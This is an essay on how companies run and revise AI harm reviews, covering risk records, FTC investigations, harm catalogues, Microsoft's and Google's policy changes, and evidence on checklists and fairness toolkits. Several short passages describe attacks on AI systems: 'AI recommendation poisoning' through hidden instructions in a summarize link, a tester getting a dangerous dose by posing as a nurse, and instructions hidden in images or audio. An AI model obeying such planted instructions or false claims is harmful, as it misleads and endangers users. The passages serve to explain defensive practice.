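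A sensible rule would let a reviewer put a release on hold, and let only someone senior to both the reviewer and the head of the product overrule the hold, with written reasons. Otherwise, the person with the most to gain from a launch could ignore the objection. Reviewers with this power may become too cautious, since people rarely blame them for the benefits lost when a product is cancelled. A deadline for deciding each hold would help.

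### Recording the residual risk

The person who signs needs to know what they are accepting. "Residual risk: low" tells them almost nothing. For the health chatbot, a useful record might read: "The assistant asks about recent travel in 96 of 100 test conversations about leg pain. In the other four, it may tell someone with a clot to rest. The head of the health group accepted this on 3 May for a release to 5,000 adults. We will withdraw the feature if the rate falls below 95." (The figures are invented.)

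A later reviewer can check each part of this record and would notice if the product now had five million users. Customers may need some of the same information. Under its framework, Microsoft tells companies that build on its frontier models about residual risks, such as bias, that depend on how they use the models. This helps those companies but leaves them much of the work of reducing the risks.

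### Written records and legal exposure

A full record is useful before anything goes wrong. Microsoft's impact assessment guide says that the more teams document, the more easily reviewers can engage with their problems and help find mitigations. The record also shows who knew about a harm and who accepted it, which makes it harder for a company to blame a junior engineer later.

For the same reason, the record could be damaging in court. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed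 the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

The request for marketing materials shows how a harm rating could become evidence, since the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If an internal form rated a chatbot's risk to teenagers as high while an advertisement called it safe for families, a lawyer could use both to argue that the company misled consumers. On the day of the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

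The FTC's demands show only that investigators ask for these records. A manager might respond by asking staff to phone instead of writing things down, or to write "some concerns" instead of "this could kill someone". There doesn't seem to be any public evidence on whether AI companies' staff have started to write less. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because a company that discouraged written warnings probably wouldn't keep a record of doing so.

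Writing less may not protect a company much. If a harm occurs and the company has no record of discussing it, a court may conclude that nobody considered it. A record of a reasonable decision could help the defence, even if the decision turned out badly. Investigators can also question witnesses under oath about unwritten conversations, such as phone calls. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC sent demands on 26 October for Anthropic executives to testify.

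## Keeping the catalogue and guidelines current

A harms catalogue starts to go out of date as soon as a company finishes it. A catalogue written in early 2023 might have careful entries on chatbots that invent facts, but probably nothing on an assistant that remembers a user's divorce or an agent that sends emails. A team reviewing one of these newer products could work through every entry honestly and still miss the product's most serious harm.

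### Who changes an entry, and when

Each entry, like each guideline, needs a named owner, who decides on proposed changes. When the owner leaves, the company names a successor. The owner should review the entry after any of five kinds of event. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A traveller with a blood clot follows the health chatbot's advice to rest, and collapses | Add the conversation as a worked example |
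| New capability | The chatbot starts to remember users between conversations | Add an entry on outdated facts, such as a pregnancy that has ended |
| New law | A state requires chatbots to direct suicidal users to a helpline | Turn the advice on helplines into a requirement |
| Red-team finding | A tester obtains a dangerous dose by claiming to be a nurse | Add false claims of expertise, with a test for them |
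| Reviewers' questions | Three reviewers ask in one month whether a sleep tracker is a health product | Rewrite the guideline's trigger |

Reviewers' questions are the easiest of these to lose, because a reviewer who gets a quick answer from a colleague has no reason to tell anyone else.

Some harms develop too gradually to trigger a review. For example, recruiters who use the interview tool might slowly stop listening to candidates, with no single incident for anyone to report. The entry's owner therefore also needs to review it on a fixed date. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a register of the main risks to people and reviewing the mitigations regularly, such as every quarter or year. It also recommends a working complaints process, partly because complaints show how risks are changing,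 and warns that people tend to treat a one-off assessment as permanently true.

Their advice comes from experience rather than an experiment. They chose points they often repeated to the organisations they advise. Four of the five worked at Google when they contributed.

### Version history and old reviews

When the owner changes an entry, she should keep the old wording and record the date, the reason and who approved the change. It also helps to label each change as tighter, looser or only clearer. The history of an entry on missed medical emergencies might look like this:

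- Version 1, March 2025: covers wrong medical facts.
- Version 2, November 2025: adds accurate answers that lack context. Tighter, because of the calf-pain conversation.
- Version 3, June 2026: adds remembered facts that are no longer true. Tighter, because the chatbot now has a memory.

If each review records the version it used, anyone who opens an assessment from December 2025 will know that the team didn't have to consider memory.

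People may disagree about whether an update clarifies a policy or changes it. In early 2026, Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework, the rules for its most capable models. In one part of a report, Microsoft says the update clarified how it tracks dangers such as loss of control and did not change operational policy. In another part, it lists the update among its new work on emerging risks and says the purpose was to address loss of control. Both descriptions could be true if staff were already tracking loss of control before the framework covered it. Publishing the old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each change, would let readers judge.

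A company can't repeat every review whenever somebody edits an entry, so it needs a rule for reopening old ones. A workable rule could have three steps:

1. Search the register for released products with the feature that the change concerns.
2. Ask each of those teams one factual question.
3. Reopen a review only if the answer could change the original decision.

Suppose a company has 2,500 products and adds an entry to its catalogue on chatbots that remember things users want them to forget. The register shows that 140 products have a memory. Of these, 115 already let users see and delete what the product remembers, so reviewers reopen only the reviews of the other 25.

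The search works only if the register lists features as well as product names. When Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications, teams record the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry, which would help. But Microsoft doesn't say whether it reopens old reviews when it adds a risk to its taxonomy. An annual update, which its 2022 standard required, would eventually pick up the change, but a product that passed review the day before the change could stay in use for another year under the old entry.

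Teams can repeat tests more easily than meetings. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source tool that turns red-team findings and past incidents into tests that engineers can run automatically as they change their code. If a tester tricks one chatbot by claiming to be a nurse, other teams could try the same trick on their own chatbots that night. The tool won't find a harm that nobody has written a test for.

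### How Microsoft revised its standard

Microsoft went about four years between the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard and the recent rewrite. In between, it relied on extra requirements and interim guidance for generative AI, memory and computer-use agents. Interim guidance gives teams an answer without making them wait for a new standard, but the rules accumulate. A team building an agent with a memory may have had to read the standard, the generative AI requirements and at least two pieces of guidance, and work out how they fitted together.

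The Emerging Technologies program gives product teams early advice based on the company's AI principles, while both the technology and the law are unsettled. AI memory is a good example of why the program is useful. Microsoft held a workshop with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, on how AI products build, store and use memories, and used the findings to refine its policies.

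Microsoft's researchers identified a threat they call "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "summarize with AI" button on its website, and the button's link contains hidden instructions. A visitor who clicks it may get an ordinary summary, but the assistant may also remember an instruction to favour that company's products. A catalogue that treated memory only as a privacy risk would omit this threat. Microsoft doesn't explain which findings changed which rules, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a discovery like this reaches product teams.

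Early advice can stay "interim" for years because nobody has to decide what to do with it. An expiry date would help. After 12 months, say, the owner would have to make the advice a requirement, rewrite it or drop it.

To rewrite the standard, Microsoft brought together more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including researchers, engineers, policy and security staff, and product developers. It also analysed more than 100 laws and consulted outside experts. Involving engineers should have made the requirements more practical, since engineers can point out early that a rule is impossible to test. But a large group can also agree on vague wording that each team interprets differently. It's hard to know whether that happened without the text of the standard.

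People outside the company may notice harms that its staff wouldn't list. Microsoft worked with 131 students aged 12 to 18 in India and Singapore on a guide to AI companions. Forty per cent feared that depending on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". Microsoft held these sessions for the guide rather than the standard, but a catalogue owner could use answers like these to write new entries.

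Microsoft now plans to update the requirements regularly, using feedback from the teams that apply them, although it gives no schedule.

### What people report after release

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In Microsoft's chart of cases by type, 13% are "AI-derived harm". The chart may not cover the same cases as these counts, so combining the figures could be misleading.

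The centre also handles ordinary security flaws, so it isn't clear how many of the 11,000 submissions were about AI. Dividing 600 by 11,000 gives about 5%, but this may not be the share of AI reports that became full cases.

The chart most likely covers the 600 or so escalated cases, since the text introduces it that way. But its smallest category is 0.1%, and one case out of 600 would round to 0.2%, so the total must be at least 667. That still fits "more than 600" and would mean roughly 90 cases of AI-derived harm. If the chart covered all 11,000 submissions, there would be more than 1,400 such cases.

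Microsoft doesn't define "AI-derived harm" either. The term probably means harmful output, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a researcher persuaded a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and then reported it, the case could well count. The 13% is therefore not a count of people harmed by Microsoft's products. Microsoft also warns that the data is "inherently noisy" and shows general trends rather than precise measurements.

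Rejected reports are also worth reading. In the same chart, 28% of cases were "not a vulnerability", 7.4% were "not a safety harm", and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. Microsoft attributes the 28% to people still learning what its bug bar covers. But if many people report the same thing and staff keep rejecting it, the bug bar may be too narrow.

Microsoft first extended its bug bar to AI in August 2023, to cover new kinds of security vulnerability, according to its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version also covers harmful content. Microsoft promises to keep updating the list based on trends in the cases people submit.

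Many of those people are security researchers, so they don't represent typical users. The trends Microsoft describes are mostly new forms of attack, such as instructions hidden in audio, images or QR codes. The traveller with the sore calf is unlikely to write to a security response centre, and she may never learn that the chatbot should have asked about her flight. The centre also doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which Microsoft handles through other channels, so the figures probably leave out one of the most serious harms. A company that revised its catalogue from these reports alone would learn very little about users other than attackers.

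A reported flaw can justify a revision even if nobody was hurt. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which customers use to check who opened what. Microsoft had captured the activity in a separate logging system. The company searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. A catalogue owner could still add "nobody can tell afterwards which files the AI opened" to the privacy entry and ask other teams whether their products have the same gap.

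### Testing a catalogue against recorded incidents

A company can also check its catalogue against what has gone wrong elsewhere. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale by comparing the risks that developers and researchers write about with incidents in the news.

In July 2024, for the views of developers, the team downloaded 461,181 model cards (short documents that describe an AI model) from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections were unfilled templates. The team used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the rest, then removed duplicates, which left a catalogue of 2,863 risks. For the views of researchers, the team used 967 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository. For real harms, it used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

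They then sorted all three sources into the same seven categories. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and systems that fail or lack ability (37%). These two categories made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the developers' main worries were reasonable. The table shows the other five categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
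| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The biggest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers overlook this kind of harm because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

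The sorting method might explain part of the gap between researchers and incidents, but the gap between developers and incidents is too large to be explained this way. GPT-4o sorted the incidents, while people had already sorted the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it classified 32 of them (about 3% of the total) as malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. If it did the same with the incidents, this could explain much of the difference between 17% and 22%.

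The developers' percentages also include repeated text, because many people copy the risk section from a popular model's card and the comparison counted every copy. The comparison therefore measures what developers publish, which may not be what they think. Rao and colleagues had no access to companies' internal catalogues, which may well cover malicious use better. In the AIR 2024 comparison, every company's public policies mentioned criminal activity.

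Incident reports also tend to miss slow harms, so the 4% for social, economic and environmental harm doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it. A company shouldn't delete an entry just because it can't find a matching incident.

A company could run a similar test by collecting a year of incidents from its own products and its competitors'. For each incident, it would look for the catalogue entry that should have warned the team before release. Suppose 150 of 200 incidents match a clear entry, 30 match a vague one and 20 match nothing. The catalogue's owner needs to write new entries for the 20 and clarify the vague ones. For the other 150, the problem probably lies in a later step, such as the review or the mitigation.

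Vague entries are easy to overlook because they seem to match everything. Rao and colleagues found a model card that listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. This could cover the deepfake scam, but few teams would think of a scam when they read it. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk entry at least describe the situation in which someone could get hurt.

### When a revision loosens the rules

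A revision can also remove a rule, which is sometimes right. For example, if a filter stops a health assistant from discussing nappy rash, its owner should probably loosen it. Google's change to its AI Principles in February 2025 was much more controversial.

Google published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. It then ended its involvement in the project, as The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) recounts. The principles included a list of four "Applications we will not pursue":

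- weapons
- surveillance that violates international norms
- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- uses that contravene international law and human rights

An archived copy cited in Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) shows that Google's list was still online on 30 January 2025. The list was gone on 4 February. The new text, quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the technology with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

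Under the old list, a reviewer could reject a weapons project without weighing its benefits. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the core of the new principles as pursuing projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The reviewer now has to weigh the benefits, and a project team can nearly always argue that they are large, especially if it believes the product will protect soldiers' lives.

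Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave several reasons in a blog post, including global competition for leadership in AI and their view that democracies should lead its development, according to Fortune (2025). They also wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018.

The argument about democracies is serious. If Google refuses all military work, its own government may end up with worse tools than its rivals have. The argument about technology is weaker. AI has changed since 2018, but Google wrote the ban because of a weapons project, so it already knew AI could have military uses.

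EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language replaced specific commitments and could allow military and surveillance uses. In his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, Senator Edward Markey complained that Google announced the change in a blog post without stating that the commitments were gone. Fortune reported that when journalists asked about the commitments, a Google spokesperson referred them to the same post.

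Markey's complaint is hard to answer, even for someone who agrees with the new policy. A year later, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) called the principles Google's "north star". The principles have kept their 2018 name, so a new employee could easily assume that the contents haven't changed either. A version history would have shown the deleted list and the reason for deleting it. A company could also require more senior approval for loosening a rule than for tightening one, since the people who want a rule removed often have a product they want to launch.

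Google's change removed a public promise. Outsiders would need evidence about particular projects since then to know whether it also changed the company's decisions.

### How often to revise

The argument for frequent revision is that the technology changes quickly. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that people who misuse AI can also change their tactics quickly, so responding promptly may matter more than keeping to an annual cycle. An outdated entry can also be worse than no entry, because a team that has ticked "memory: privacy checked" may feel it has dealt with memory.

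But every change takes engineers time to learn. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on new ways to identify threats to AI agents. If each workshop took two hours (an invented figure), that was more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. If a company changed its methods every month, engineers would soon stop attending workshops or follow whichever version they remembered.

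Frequent changes also make reviews hard to compare. Suppose reviewers rated 20% of products as high-risk in 2025 and 30% in 2026, but the company added several entries in between. The products may have become more dangerous, or the reviewers may have had more to look for. To find out, the company could use the 2026 catalogue to re-rate a sample of the 2025 products as they were in 2025. If about 30% come out as high-risk, the products' risk has probably changed very little. Automated tests make this easier if the company keeps the old ones. ASSERT, Microsoft's tool for turning written rules into tests, uses versioned test data and scoring methods so that others can rerun the same evaluation.

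It seems best to update different parts of the catalogue on different schedules. The top-level headings should last for years, since people can lose a job or suffer an injury whatever the technology. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest international human rights, which have been interpreted for decades, as durable headings. Examples, tests and mechanisms could change every quarter, in one batch with a short summary of the changes. Only a severe harm, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, would justify a change the same day.

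The company also has to decide which version applies to teams that are partway through a review when an entry changes. Letting them finish under the old version is fair, unless the change is urgent. But some teams will then register early to avoid a stricter rule, so the old version should expire after perhaps three months.

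## Judging whether harm reviews work

A company can keep its catalogue up to date and review every worrying product without knowing whether it has protected anyone. It can count its reviews but not the harms they prevented, because people don't report harms that didn't happen. Most public evidence is therefore about what practitioners do and what they think of it.

### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that involved industry practitioners, and read them all without using generative AI.

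The studies suggest that companies do much more responsible-AI work than they used to. In earlier studies, many developers had never used or even heard of a tool for it. Since 2023, many have told researchers that they use such tools and have adapted them to their own work. Developers once tested for unfair treatment of different groups mostly after a public scandal or because one colleague cared, but some companies now test for it routinely. At some, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

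Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies, so part of the change could come from who took part. One study avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important, though this is their impression rather than a record of what their companies did.

The review also found long-standing problems. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Teams have too few people and too little time, so they test for bias only superficially. Leaders often resist concerns that would delay a launch. Startups find it even harder to prioritize this work.

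More than 100 papers report that tools and guidelines are too general to use. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives in the US and Europe, organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines didn't match particular stages of development. People who build chatbots want tools that can check a whole conversation for problems such as emotional manipulation, but the standard fairness tools are for systems that sort people or things into categories.

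Harm reviews can become more common even if companies give them low priority. A company can adopt a review form in a week, but it has to keep paying for the time employees need to think about their answers.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, not companies that have it. Researchers who ask people about obstacles at work nearly always hear about a lack of time. All nine reviewers had also written papers that met their own criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work.

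The evidence is mostly Western as well. Authors at US institutions contributed to 45% of the papers and authors at British ones to 17%. Deng and colleagues give two figures for the share of studies with US participants, about 80% and about 38%, but even the lower one represents far more studies than the nine that included anyone from Asia. This matters because workplaces differ, and a review process that relies on junior staff speaking up might work well in one company and fail in another. One study linked German practitioners' ethical frameworks to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company operates. Several studies of Asian practitioners describe organisations that put innovation ahead of ethics.

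Only two of the 161 studies are controlled experiments, so together they are much better evidence of how people experience this work than of what it achieves.

### A fairness checklist

Some of the most detailed evidence on forms concerns a single AI fairness checklist, which Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They interviewed 14 people, drafted the checklist and revised it over two rounds of workshops. Participants stuck notes beside the items they wanted to change, and coloured dots beside those their teams would find especially easy or hard.

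The checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch. It mainly lists topics for teams to discuss, whereas most earlier AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions. One early item is to scrutinise the team's plans for potential harms, such as stereotyping, and to weigh the benefits and harms for different groups.

Some participants still worried about checkbox compliance, which means completing a form to satisfy a requirement without thinking about the harms it lists. One expected a procedural approach to produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered people who had completed a software security checklist and assumed they were safe: "And they were not good." A third warned that teams could easily game numerical targets, which the checklist does not include.

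Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether the checklist reduced harm. By 2020, they had carefully documented what practitioners hoped for and feared, and they planned to try the checklist with real teams.

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, gave the checklist to 13 practitioners from seven organisations and asked them to adapt it to their own products. This took work, such as when a health team had to add rules about patient data. Others wanted to build the checklist into their project management software. One participant loved a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

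Participants also didn't know who should own the adapted checklist, who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a release because of the answers. One said that people would treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project. The same person thought it was useful for people who engaged with it in good faith, but didn't know how to get a company to engage that way.

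This study is thin evidence that practitioners now fit checklists into their everyday work, though Deng and colleagues cite it as a sign that they do. Only six of the 13 participants had used any checklist at work, and two of those six had used checklists for sales and system design, unrelated to responsible AI. Just three had used the fairness checklist, so most of the others were describing what they would do with it. Two of the review's authors also worked on both checklist studies, so these sources are less independent than they look.

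### Fairness toolkits

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examines whether software can become a formality, as a form can, even though it produces measurements. The study involved 30 practitioners and focused on fairness toolkits, which calculate whether a model's results differ between groups and offer ways to reduce the gaps. Some participants already knew one of two popular toolkits. The rest described how they would build a model, took a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare their approach before and after the tutorial.

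The toolkits made people more aware of fairness measures and more likely to use them, but had no effect on whether they considered broader harms. They could also encourage a checkbox culture, in which people didn't think about what the measures leave out. With the interview tool, for instance, a toolkit could show that transcription errors were equally common for every accent, but it wouldn't prompt the team to ask whether candidates should have to agree to be recorded to get an interview.

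Deng and colleagues report that many participants ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. A fairness measurement can therefore be as uninformative as a ticked box on a checklist.

Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through the toolkits' own online communities. The participants were unpaid and typically joined because they wanted to learn about harms or help research, so ordinary developers may be less thoughtful about harms. Participants' training and their employers' incentives also affected what they did, as well as the toolkit, so replacing a bad form with good software is unlikely to be enough if the company rewards only speed.

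Since then, practitioners have reported using toolkits more, but researchers still find people misreading the results. Balayn (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, still found no standard for which harms developers worry about or how they respond. Generative AI has also made fairness harder to measure. A team can compare rejection rates between two groups of applicants, but it is much less clear what counts as a fair answer from a chatbot.

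### Checklists in surgery

Surgical teams also use checklists, and researchers have measured patient outcomes. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that staff pause to go through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and at the end of the operation. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* gives the results of the WHO's 2009 study in eight hospitals. After the hospitals adopted the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

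The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to use a checklist, and a 2014 study found no significant change in deaths or complications. Deaths fell by 8.5%, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, but a difference of that size could have been due to chance. The study shows that any benefit was probably much smaller than in the eight hospitals, but not that the checklist was useless.

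How hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. Ontario moved quickly and organised little support, whereas South Carolina ran a long programme to help hospitals use the checklist well, and deaths there fell by 22%, according to *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*. Ordering staff to complete a checklist doesn't ensure that surgeons listen when a nurse reads it out. However, hospitals that can sustain a long programme may also be better run in other ways.

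How much a checklist helps also depends on how much risk patients faced before it was introduced. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a hospital in Chile where deaths fell, suggests that a checklist may help most where standards of care are not yet high. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality* found the largest absolute benefits in emergency surgery in less developed countries, where more patients die. For example, a checklist that prevents a fifth of deaths saves three patients in every 1,000 if 15 would otherwise have died, but one if five would have.

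The studies also differ in how well they rule out other causes. If a hospital hires better anaesthetists in the year it adopts a checklist, a simple comparison of deaths before and after can't separate the two effects. A Scottish study dealt with this better by also looking at patients who didn't have surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6% with the checklist, while the other patients showed no similar improvement. This makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so other parts of the programme may account for some of the benefit.

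A technology company that emails the same form to every team and sets a deadline is more like Ontario than South Carolina. Every team might complete the form, but the company might gain very little else from the process.

### Where the comparison with surgery fails

A surgical checklist mostly reminds people of things they already know they should do, such as confirming they have the right patient, but an AI team often doesn't know what it should do. It can't tick off "make the summary fair to candidates", because people disagree about what would be fair and the team may have no way to achieve it.

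Madaio and colleagues thought in 2020 that structural engineering was a better model than surgery. Engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed what could go wrong with a building, including problems that nobody listed in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work, and less than there is for surgery, perhaps because buildings take so long to finish and no two projects are alike.

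Surgeons also learn the outcomes of their work. A hospital knows how many operations it did and can count how many patients died within 30 days. If a summary omits a candidate's best answer, the candidate and the company that made the tool will probably never know. The surgical team is also in the room with the patient it could hurt, while a product team may finish its review months before the first candidate is interviewed.

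A very large company could still test its review questions in something like a surgical trial. Suppose 5% of its products cause a serious incident within a year of release, and a better set of questions would halve that. The company would need to review about 900 products with each set of questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft reviews enough generative AI products in a year to do this. The company could give the new questions to a randomly chosen half of its teams. The other teams would use the old questions for a year before switching, because it would be wrong to leave risky products without any review.

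Counting the incidents that teams report could make the new questions look worse, because teams that have just had a thorough review may be quicker to recognise and report a harm. It would be better for people who don't know which questions each team answered to search complaints and records for both groups. A company with 50 products couldn't learn much from such a trial and has to rely on weaker evidence.

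### Signs that a review has become a formality

Some of that evidence is in the company's own files. The table lists signs that teams are treating harm reviews as a formality. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions rather than proof.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Teams complete forms after launch | Compare the dates of the first answers and the release | The team moved its answers from an older form |
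| Answers match another product's | Search for identical passages | Both products use the same component |
| No product ever changes | Compare designs from before and after review | Teams fix problems before the review starts |
| Almost every harm gets the same rating | Count the ratings | The company makes very similar products |
| Nobody knows who could stop the release | Ask three members of the team separately | The company has just reorganised |

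A form completed too late is the easiest problem to spot. Deng and colleagues describe a common failure in which teams leave the work until just before deployment or even after it, and Nahar and colleagues found a team that had done this. A form completed that late can't influence the design, but a reviewer who reads only the answers might still think it excellent.

Copied answers can be harmful even when the team means well. Madaio and colleagues (2024) cite a team that reused its documentation template from one dataset for a second that seemed similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be very important for the new data, so the team left them out again. A reviewer who finds a copied answer could ask the team to name one difference between the two products, and then ask whether the answer still holds.

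The most worrying sign is that no product ever changes. If a company has reviewed 200 products and can't point to a changed feature, a delayed launch or a dropped use, then either its teams are extraordinarily good or the reviews have little effect. Early drafts can help show which is true. If the first design of a health chatbot had no follow-up questions and the team added them while preparing for its review, the process helped even though the reviewer had no changes to request.

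A company should be careful about turning these signs into targets. If it rewards reviewers for the number of changes they obtain, they may ask for trivial ones, and teams may leave an obvious problem in the design for the reviewer to find. The company could also test reviewers directly by giving them an assessment of an imaginary product with a serious harm hidden in the details. If only three reviewers in ten notice that a wellness diary sends its entries to the user's employer, the company learns that most of them missed a serious harm, which a count of completed forms would not show.

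### Sorting incidents by the step that failed

Incidents are better evidence of whether reviews work than completed forms, because in an incident something has gone wrong. The catalogue's owner can check whether each incident has an entry, but an entry doesn't help if the team never discussed it. The owner can learn more by tracing each incident through the whole review to find the earliest step that failed.

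Suppose a company collects 40 incidents in a year, all involving products that went through a review. The numbers and examples are invented.

| Earliest step that failed | Incidents | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue had no entry | 8 | A chatbot congratulates a user on a pregnancy that has ended | A new entry |
| The catalogue had an entry, but nobody raised the harm | 14 | The team wrote "N/A" under employment | Better questions, or a reviewer who follows up |
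| The team raised the harm but rated it too low | 10 | The team assumed that few people would ask about leg pain | Usage data and outside experts |
| The team chose a mitigation that failed | 8 | A filter blocks threats in English but not in Polish | More realistic tests |

Adding entries to the catalogue could address at most the first eight of these incidents (20%), and possibly fewer, because teams might overlook the new entries too. A longer list could also make the second group larger if people skimmed it. The 14 harms that nobody raised are the biggest group, so a company would probably do better to train its reviewers or give them more time.

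To sort incidents this way, the company needs records of which version of the catalogue the team used, what the team wrote in its assessment, how it rated the harm and how it tested the mitigation. Without those records, the company can't tell whether nobody raised a harm or someone raised it in a meeting and it was then forgotten. The person who sorts the incidents shouldn't be responsible for any of the steps under review. A catalogue's owner, for example, will be tempted to decide that a vague entry such as "inaccurate output" covered the incident and that the reviewer was therefore at fault.

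Likelihood ratings are especially hard to judge afterwards, because a harm that has happened looks as if it was always likely. If a team gave a harm a 10% chance and it happened, the rating may still have been correct, so the company has to look at many ratings together. Out of 100 harms that teams rated at 10%, about ten should happen. If 30 do, the teams are too optimistic.

Some incidents don't belong in the table. If a company knew that its chatbot would fail to ask about travel in four of every 100 conversations about leg pain, and an executive accepted that risk, every step may have worked as intended. The company should ask whether the executive was right to accept it. It should also keep a separate count of incidents from products cleared at triage, since no reviewer had a chance to question the teams behind them.

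A more basic weakness of the table is that it includes only failures. The 40 incidents can't show whether the reviews prevented five other harms or 500. They also omit harms nobody reported, as when a candidate never found out why she was rejected. The largest group isn't necessarily the most important, because one of the eight failed mitigations could have led to a death while all 14 unraised harms were minor.

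The method is most useful for comparing one year with the next. If the company retrains its reviewers, then releases as many products as the year before and looks for incidents just as hard, a fall in unraised harms from 14 to 5 probably means the training helped, while a fall from 14 to 11 could easily be luck.

### The case for imperfect reviews

People who defend reviews can point to benefits that don't depend on predicting every harm, such as a shared vocabulary. A data science manager in the 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues had used a different ethics checklist at the start of projects. If someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer back to that first conversation instead of starting the argument again. This is one person's account, but it is based on actual use of a checklist.

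Reviews can also give people standing to raise a concern. In the 2020 study, a participant whose company had no set point for objections felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. One had seen teams start delaying releases over accessibility problems for disabled users only after accessibility became part of the formal checks. Similarly, some research on surgical checklists found that nurses felt more able to speak up and surgeons were more likely to listen.

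A formal process also protects the time people need for the work. Another participant explained that a team with too much to do first drops whatever isn't official, however much its members care. This is a good reason not to rely on conscientious employees in place of a formal process.

The record is the benefit of a harm review that companies can most easily abuse. It lets someone who joins a project midway see what the team has considered, and it lets an investigator see who accepted a risk. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone thought about what they were signing, as the approvals of Meta's chatbot standards showed. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on US employers, which responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal procedures that could exist without any real change in how they treated people. Legal scholars have found that courts may nevertheless accept such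 procedures as evidence that a company took proper care. A harm review could protect a company in the same way without helping the people its products affect.

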